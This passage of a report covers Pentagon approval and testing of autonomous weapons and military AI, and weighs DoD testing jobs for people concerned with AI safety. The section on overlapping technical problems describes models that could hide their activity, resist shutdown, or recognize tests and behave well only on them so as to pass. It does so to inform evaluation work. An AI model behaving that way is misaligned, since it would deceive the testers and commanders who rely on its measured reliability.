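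As of June 30, 2026, they found no public sign that the committee existed, although DoD did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the department's plans. On August 18, Kane and Chaudhry reported that DoD had set up none of the three bodies. The board cannot waive a statute, but DoD can still miss a statutory deadline, leaving Congress to hold hearings or withhold money.

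Congress may also put more of the push for speed into law. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act includes an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". It also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could show testers where systems fail in service.

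## Approval of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials above the program manager to review test evidence for certain autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. They check the test plans at the first review and the test results at the second.

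The latest public version of Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that this version revised the original 2012 policy without radically changing it.

### Which weapons need a review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular column of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon programmed to attack any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

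The vehicle detector falls outside the directive while it runs on an unarmed drone. It would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon on an armed drone whose operator picks each target, and part of an autonomous weapon if the drone could pick targets and fire by itself.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

| Exempt weapon | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use | An armed drone whose operator chooses every target |
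| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and target only equipment | A gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disables drones |

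"Supervised" means an operator can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Supervision can fail, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A new missile defense system of the same kind would probably be exempt from the senior review.

Exempt weapons still need realistic developmental and operational testing. The directive requires this regardless of how DoD buys the weapon or whether it is on the operational test director's oversight list. On paper, this closes the gap in faster purchasing routes that worried the director's staff.

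The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. It does not prohibit any type of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside DoD, that it does.

### What the officials have to verify

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the development review. For the fielding review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials in each review must approve the weapon.

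Early research needs no review, as Breaking Defense explained when the directive's 2023 version appeared. Formal development starts at a milestone in major programs and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, even if it is still a prototype.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow this |
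| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate check, but testing must give confidence that it does |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in conditions, data and use |
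| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against an active opponent | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The testing includes verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, a weapon built to a specification for desert roads could pass verification but fail validation for use in a town.

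The directive does not define "appropriate" human judgment or require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, target type and time limit before launching the weapon. Whether that is enough depends partly on how well the commander can predict what the weapon will do, which testers can measure.

The directive sets no numerical standard for safety either. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The amount of testing must reflect the possible consequences of a mistake.

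The directive quotes the five 2020 ethical principles in full. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy added another meaning to the term Responsible AI but did not amend the directive, so the officials still have to check for "unintended bias" in a weapon's AI. The under secretary for research and the CDAO are supposed to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

### Who prepares and checks the evidence

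The military service that wants the weapon submits the request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which works for the under secretary for policy. The directive does not specify who writes the request, but the writers would normally include the program's engineers, testers and lawyers.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the senior officials examine the request. Its members represent the three under secretaries, DoD's general counsel, the CDAO, the operational test director, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. All must be federal employees or active-duty troops, not contractors. Before a service submits a request, the group can also tell it whether the weapon needs a review and help it deal with likely objections.

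A tester in the working group can ask for missing data or advise against approval, but the group has no vote. The directive does not require the approval request to include a tester's dissent. A tester in the program who disagrees with the program's evidence therefore needs a colleague in the working group, or a superior, to pass the objection on.

Two of the group's members, including the CDAO's representative, come from offices under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who also votes on whether to approve development. The operational test director's representative is more independent but comes from a depleted office.

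### A loitering munition from application to decision

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Most drones become useless when an opponent cuts their link to the operator, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Army therefore wants the munition to use a version of the vehicle detector to find missile launchers, and to attack them without human approval.

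The munition selects its own targets and is not used for defense, so it needs both reviews. The program manager could avoid the reviews by removing the autonomous mode and having an operator approve each target, but the munition would then be much less useful under jamming. A munition with both autonomous and operator-approved modes would still need review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how DoD intends to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that some weapons capable of acting autonomously enter service as semi-autonomous ones. If the Army fielded such a weapon as semi-autonomous, a commander would need approval before using its autonomous mode.

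The Army's test plan must address the risk that the munition will attack a civilian truck. The contractor proposes to show the software 300 civilian trucks. If it attacks none of them, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it would attack fewer than 1 in 100. But if a typical flight passes 20 civilian trucks, an error rate of 1 percent per truck would mean a chance of about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰) of attacking at least one.

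The tester wants to show that the chance is below 1 percent per flight. If q is the error rate per truck, this requires:

(1 − q)²⁰ ≥ 0.99, so q ≤ 0.0005 approximately

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 5,961.5

The test therefore needs 5,962 different trucks and no mistakes. Most of the trucks can come from recorded footage and simulation, followed by flights without a live warhead. As with the vehicle detector, they must be independent and representative examples.

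If the manager rejects the larger test, the tester can raise the 18 percent figure with the working group. A member can then advise the three officials that the plan is too weak for a weapon that could kill civilians. Any of them can withhold approval until the Army improves the plan, and the Army cannot begin formal development without approval.

Suppose the officials approve the improved plan and the Army runs its tests, with the operational test director's approval if the munition is on the oversight list. In the tests, the munition works well over open desert, but near towns it sometimes mistakes trucks carrying long pipes for launchers. The tester can report the failure and recommend a limit on use, but cannot stop the Army from asking for approval to field the munition everywhere. The officials could reject the request or approve the munition only for open desert.

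The limit would have some effect, because using the munition in a substantially different environment requires new reviews for development and fielding. Substantial changes to its algorithms, missions or targets, or to the countermeasures DoD expects from opponents, also require new reviews. The directive does not specify how much retraining counts as a substantial change. After the initial operational test, software changes need further testing to make sure critical safety features still work, but a monthly update may not need a new senior review.

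### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. If the reviews were waived for the munition, the Army would still have to test it and conduct a legal review under other parts of the directive, but the three officials would no longer have to check that the Army had done this properly. It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board could also waive the reviews, since they are DoD policy.

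Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defense act requires DoD to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, as it must now do for waivers. Neither rule requires DoD to publish a list of reviews.

No public count of reviews appears to exist. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been reviewed, and the later Lawfare article found no evidence that this had changed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that DoD would not discuss them. DoD may have held reviews in secret, or its programs may have stayed within the exemptions. Without a count, outsiders cannot tell how often the officials reject a weapon or whether testers' objections affect their decisions.

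### The update due in September 2026

In his June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. DoD does not appear to have published an update. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued an update that is not public. The 2023 version remains the best available guide to the process, though parts may be out of date.

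The White House gave few instructions about the contents of the update. It must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy, which includes rigorous testing. Trump did not order Hegseth to keep the senior reviews or to abolish them.

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande welcome the annual reviews because the technology changes quickly. They also want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. If a program in an operations center assigned targets to 50 armed drones and ordered them to attack, officials who examined only the drones could miss the software that made the decisions.

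This is a good argument for reviewing such software, but the proposal needs to define more clearly what the directive would cover. Bondar and Mande define an autonomous weapon as an agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They then suggest the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The vehicle detector's alerts could lead to a strike, although it does not attack anything itself. If the directive covered every such tool, the same few officials might have too many reviews to do any carefully.

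Bondar and Mande also want DoD to experiment with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from the autonomous systems it uses in Ukraine. The directive permits this because it does not count tests, exercises and experiments as fielding. Just Security favors a smaller revision that tightens the definitions.

Critics are more worried about the speed of the rewrite. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American troops and allies. He asked how DoD would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. There was no text to judge, so he was objecting to what the update might do. His concern had some basis, because Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied that DoD would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control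 Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Some members of Congress want to put limits into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that a provision Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes another bill that would write some of the testing rules into law and require DoD to report incidents to Congress. If Congress passes these measures, Hegseth could not remove their requirements by rewriting the directive.

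## Why these jobs attract people concerned with AI safety

People who work on AI safety try to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or a loss of human control. Some are drawn to jobs testing military AI. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's Opportunities Board, a job site for people who want to do as much good as they can, advertised a job for a computer scientist to test AI at Fort Belvoir, an Army base in Virginia, for $121,785 to $158,322 a year. The board listed the job under AI safety and rated its impact as direct and high.

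80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, is more cautious. Its guide *AI policy in the US government* includes DoD among the departments that matter for AI policy, but warns of "significant potential for harm" there and says that 80,000 Hours has not recommended many DoD roles. The guide is undated but mentions the coming midterm elections, so it probably dates from 2026, after the cuts to the testing and responsible AI offices.

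Some of the older advice is still online. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy*, written in 2019 and revised in July 2023, urged "a significant number of people" to build expertise for government work on AI. Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical specialists in government, publishes agency guides under the name Emerging Tech Policy Careers. Its *US Federal Agency Profiles* includes guides to DoD (August 2024) and the Office of the Secretary of Defense (October 2024). In June 2026 Horizon acknowledged that some of its agency guides were a little outdated, so readers of the DoD guides may want to check whether an office still has the staff and powers it had in 2024.

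### How far the technical problems overlap

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Safety researchers study all four properties but often ask different questions about them. The table paraphrases the White House's definitions and adds examples.

| Property | Definition | What a safety researcher might ask | What a DoD tester might do |
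|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often does a language model invent facts? | Check summaries against the original reports |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Can unusual wording make a model ignore its safety training? | Run the vehicle detector over towns, or on trucks under netting |
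| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | Did training change the model's goals, or only its answers to familiar questions? | Change a drone's mission limits and check that it stays within them |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Could a model hide what it is doing, or resist being shut down? | Have operators stop the system over a poor data link |

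AI safety research and DoD testing overlap closely on reliability and robustness, where researchers and testers could share methods and even software. They overlap less on steerability, which the Council on Foreign Relations interprets as following "the commander's intent". A tester can check whether a system obeys a new order, but safety researchers also want to know whether it would obey when nobody was checking.

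An ordinary test can be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a tester requires a language model to write 59 summaries of intelligence reports without inventing a detail. A model that invents details in 10 percent of its summaries has only a 0.2 percent chance of passing (0.9⁵⁹). But if the model recognizes nine out of ten test reports as tests, and makes no mistakes on those, its error rate during the test falls to 1 percent and its chance of passing rises to 55 percent (0.99⁵⁹). A longer test would only measure the misleading 1 percent more precisely. The tester would have to make the test indistinguishable from real work or study the model's internal workings.

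DoD testers rarely check whether a model is concealing its plans. The department's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative models, and most of the CDAO's ready-made tools are for image models, such as vehicle detectors, which don't make plans. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does more closely related work. According to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, the center is developing tests for scenarios in which people lose control of a model. Its future role is uncertain because some testing may move to the National Security Agency and other offices.

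Research jobs may also be a better match than testing jobs. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties, if Congress funds it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, is a likely place for some of that work. *AICRAFT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited alignment researchers to apply for a DARPA-funded project.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) questions whether military testing would benefit from AI safety methods. It argues that AI developers have replaced established safety engineering with vaguer methods of their own, which it calls "safety revisionism", and that this has lowered the standard military systems must meet. For instance, a team might spend a week trying to provoke dangerous answers from a model, fix the ones it finds, and declare the model safe. This can reveal serious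 faults, but it does not show how often the model fails in normal use. A weapons engineer would want to measure that rate and compare it with an acceptable limit.

This is a good reason for people from AI safety to learn the older methods before trying to improve them. But those methods can miss a model that behaves differently during tests, so DoD needs people who know both the older methods and AI safety.

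### High stakes and few specialists

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command drew up and ranked about 1,000 targets with the help of Claude, which it ran through Maven. If 1 percent of a list that size were uncaught errors, it would contain ten wrong targets. A tester who reduced the error rate, or persuaded commanders to allow more time for checking, could save lives without working on the more speculative risks of AI.

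Specialists have been scarce for years. In May 2020 the JAIC was already trying to attract more testers. Shanahan, its first director, said in March 2025 that DoD was "not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said nobody in the world was better at testing than the US military services, but he worried that they had learned to test software that changed every couple of years, while AI might need updates within hours or days during a war. He wondered whether combat units should have their own qualified AI testers, with a special patch like the one Air Force Weapons School graduates receive.

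The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) calls people who combine AI with a security specialty "extremely scarce". Some agencies with important new duties have only a handful of AI staff, so one more expert can noticeably expand what an office can do. Horizon was recruiting for a fellowship at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasize the shortage. But the Responsible AI Division does have a very small staff, and a fourth employee would increase it by a third.

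However, a shortage of experts does not mean DoD is trying to hire them. The division's managers expected to leave its seven vacancies unfilled during a restructuring. On its 2026 careers page, the CDAO advertises for engineers and asks for builders who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks." An older advertisement, CDAO's *Strategy and Policy Directorate*, was for an expert to help write policy on AI safety and testing standards and to prepare DoD's positions for White House meetings. An applicant with those skills would now have a harder time finding an opening.

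People who do get these jobs may find that managers ignore their advice. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether an office controls money or rules, or can reliably influence the people who do. The operational test director's office has some control over rules, because major programs need its approval for their test plans. The Responsible AI Division controls neither money nor rules, so it has to rely on influence.

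Putting a policy into practice is often harder than thinking of it, so somebody has to do the unglamorous work. 80,000 Hours makes this argument and adds that officials often defer to experts, even fairly junior ones. Yet it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service post, because promotion takes too long. That warning may apply less to a tiny division, where even a junior employee works closely with the chief, but a reorganization can also take away such a division's work.

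### What insiders can see and say

Outsiders usually have to judge military AI from press releases and a few old figures. Staff with the right clearance can watch people use it, which can change their opinion of a system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that DARPA's air combat software had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but test pilots kept overriding it, and the maneuvers that made them switch it off were the ones that had impressed its developers. A researcher who had only the simulation results would have thought the software was ready.

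A British officer who now works in AI security writes in *High Impact Defense*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that even junior military personnel form detailed ideas of how people and systems work in practice. The officer adds that military experience is "precisely" what makes them useful to an AI security team.

However, the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check companies' proprietary systems. A government tester may see every alert that the vehicle detector raised on a secret mission but have no right to see its training data. Someone at the company may have the opposite problem. The company job could therefore offer better access than the government one for studying how a model acquired its behavior.

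Staff also cannot freely share what they learn. If a tester finds that a model fails on a classified mission, researchers elsewhere may never hear about it and may repeat the mistake. The British officer notes that secrecy keeps much useful expertise from researchers and that rules limit what people from different countries can tell each other. Someone whose main aim is to inform the public about AI risks would probably find the job frustrating.

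Staff can still speak publicly, though in general they can discuss methods much more freely than the failures of a particular system. The Department of Defense's *Program Anl (AI Test & Eval Spec)*, an advertisement for an AI specialist in the operational test director's office, listed speaking at conferences and contributing to peer-reviewed journals among the duties. The CDAO has published test methods and software. Former officials can speak about wider subjects. For example, in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Staheli (2026) testified to a congressional commission about how China's open AI models support its manufacturing.

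### Will the methods last?

Most testers cannot review every system, but people they will never meet can use a good method they develop. The CDAO, for example, wrote its test guidance for non-specialists. Testers also had to turn ethical principles into measurements, which Jane Pinelis, then the JAIC's test chief, considered difficult. ExecutiveGov reported her saying that the principles were "very qualitative" and that testers needed something "very quantifiable". Once one program has settled on a measurement, other programs can copy it.

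DoD's standards have also influenced other countries. Michael Horowitz, then a DoD policy official, said in 2023 that NATO's ethical principles for AI were very similar to DoD's and that this was no accident, according to MilitarySpot. Clark's *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment* reported in January 2024 that 51 countries had signed a US-led declaration on military AI that covers appropriate testing. The declaration does not show that any of these countries changed how they test, but their testers can cite it.

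Policy can disappear much faster. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the people behind the Responsible AI Toolkit would help carry out a new White House memo on AI in national security. Trump rescinded that memo and its associated guidance less than two years later. Attitudes inside the department also changed. In 2022 the CDAO assurance staff wrote that DoD "does not need to be fastest" and should develop AI "fast enough and better", but Hegseth's January 2026 strategy said that "speed wins".

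Technical methods seem more likely to survive such changes than policy documents. The formula for how many trucks to test is valid under any Secretary, and a contractor can keep using free test software if the office that wrote it closes. A rule requiring the test is more powerful while it lasts, but a later official can remove it. Trump also told agencies to review their AI guidance every year, so people who get guidance adopted may have to defend it at each review.

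To preserve knowledge, CNAS recommends that responsible AI offices share case studies, so that testers gradually build the kind of common experience they already have with crewed aircraft. A tester could contribute by writing up how the detector failed over towns and which test revealed the failure. That record could help the next team even if it never became official policy.

### Where former staff have gone

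Several former staff have continued to do related work:

- Jane Pinelis was the first chief of AI assurance and oversaw both testing and responsible AI. She started in that job part-time while also working as chief AI engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’*. CSIS's *Jane Pinelis* describes a later post leading a group of AI scientists who develop and test systems for DoD.
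- Diane Staheli went from the Responsible AI Division to the White House science office, where she led work on AI risk management, according to Constellation Research's *Diane Staheli*. U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Diane Staheli Bio* (2026) also lists the National Security Council and a research fellowship at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She has since returned to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.
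- Mastin, in *Defense · AI · Evaluation*, says he worked on Project Maven and at the CDAO before starting a company that tests AI for defense customers.

Pinelis has a doctorate in statistics, and Staheli had already led research groups, so both might have had distinguished careers without these jobs. All three people also stayed close to government and defense, so their careers show that the experience is valuable there, but not that it leads to a safety team at a company building advanced models.

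The match with those teams depends on the job. Apollo Research's *US/National Security Specialist* offered $150,000 to $240,000 for someone to work with defense and intelligence officials on behalf of an AI safety lab. Someone who had worked with those officials from the inside would have an obvious advantage. DiversityJobs' *AI Evaluations Research Associate* required programming skills and preferred candidates with experience in elicitation, which means using extra training, tools or other techniques to find out the most a model can do. A DoD tester who has measured how many trucks a detector finds will know a lot about sampling and test design but may never have tried elicitation, and would benefit from some practice with language models before applying.

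Fellowships offer another route. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* says that more than 90 percent of its dozens of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, including some at DoD. Horizon selects people who want such careers, so the figure does not show how much the fellowship helped. The fellowship's hosts have included two congressional committees that work on technology. Congress could use people with testing experience, since its staff have to read DoD's test reports and decide what to ask.

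### Lending approval to a doubtful system

80,000 Hours warns that people in government can do harm by suggesting that someone is managing the risks of AI when nobody is. A tester could do this without writing anything false. Suppose the tester reports that a language model invents details when two intelligence reports disagree. The program manager then writes on a slide only that DoD "tested and evaluated" the model. A commander who sees the slide may trust the model more than if nobody had tested it.

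Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related concern in 2025, when the CDAO awarded contracts to four developers of advanced models. She said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the awards allowed, and that military systems have always needed an independent assessment of a company's claims. A brief test done after DoD has decided to field a model may do little more than make the decision look careful.

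The usual argument for staying is that a conscientious tester who resigns may be replaced by a less careful one, or by nobody. A written limit on use can also prevent some harm, even if the tester would rather have stopped the system. These are good reasons to stay if the findings reach the person who decides, but much weaker ones if a manager can remove the limits from the report before anyone else reads it. The operational test director's reports on major programs go to Congress, which gives the director's staff more protection against this than testers inside a program have.

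### What each job could change in two years

Two years is a realistic period to consider. Alka Patel, the JAIC's first responsible AI chief, joined in early 2020 and left after 20 months, according to FedScoop. The plan for applying the ethical principles came out about eight months later. Staheli arrived a few weeks before it came out, and her team released the toolkit about a year and a half later.

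New employees may have even less time, because a security clearance can take most of a year. Until it comes through, a tester can do little on a classified system, though a policy adviser can start on unclassified drafts.

| Job | What the person might achieve | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The vehicle detector's test includes towns, and crews get a written limit on where to use it | The program manager rejects the advice, or crews ignore the limit |
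| Policy adviser | New AI contracts give testers access to training data | Other offices object, or a new leader drops the policy |
| Assurance engineer | Several programs adopt a standard way to link each claim about a system to its evidence | Nobody has to use it, or officials approve systems despite the gaps |

The tester affects the fewest systems but has the best chance of seeing a result, especially if the program is on the operational test director's oversight list.

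The policy adviser could affect hundreds of systems, though much of the work is administrative. Jobright's *AI Ethics Policy Analyst jobs in United States* describes a post that involves writing responsible AI policy, organizing the Responsible AI Working Council and answering requests from Congress. The council once went more than half a year without meeting, so getting it to meet regularly would be an achievement. But the adviser needs support from leaders, and current leaders have shown more interest in removing rules than in writing them.

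The assurance engineer's prospects fall in between. A clear argument about what the evidence supports can help an official set sensible limits, and other programs can reuse its structure. But the engineer depends on testers for the evidence and on officials to take it seriously. The tester's job is probably the best choice for someone who wants to reduce the risk from a particular system soon. The policy job makes more sense for someone who has good contacts in DoD and can wait for a more receptive leader.

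### Questions to ask before accepting a post

Two posts with the same title can differ greatly, so an applicant should ask about the particular office:

- Does a statute require this work, or only a DoD rule or voluntary guidance? Who can waive it?
- Who receives my findings, and can the program manager edit them first?
- When did this office last delay or restrict a system? If the details are secret, can you at least tell me whether it has happened?
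- If I disagree with an approval, can I put my reasons in the file?
- Will I have the right to see training data, test results and records from real use?
- How many of the office's posts are filled, and why did the last person in this one leave?
- What can I work on while I wait for a clearance?
- Will I test language models and AI agents, or mainly image recognition?
- What could I publish or present, and who would have to approve it?

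A hiring manager may not know all the answers, or may have reasons to give optimistic ones. 80,000 Hours recommends also talking to people who have worked in or near the office. Someone who left recently can explain what happened the last time a tester objected.
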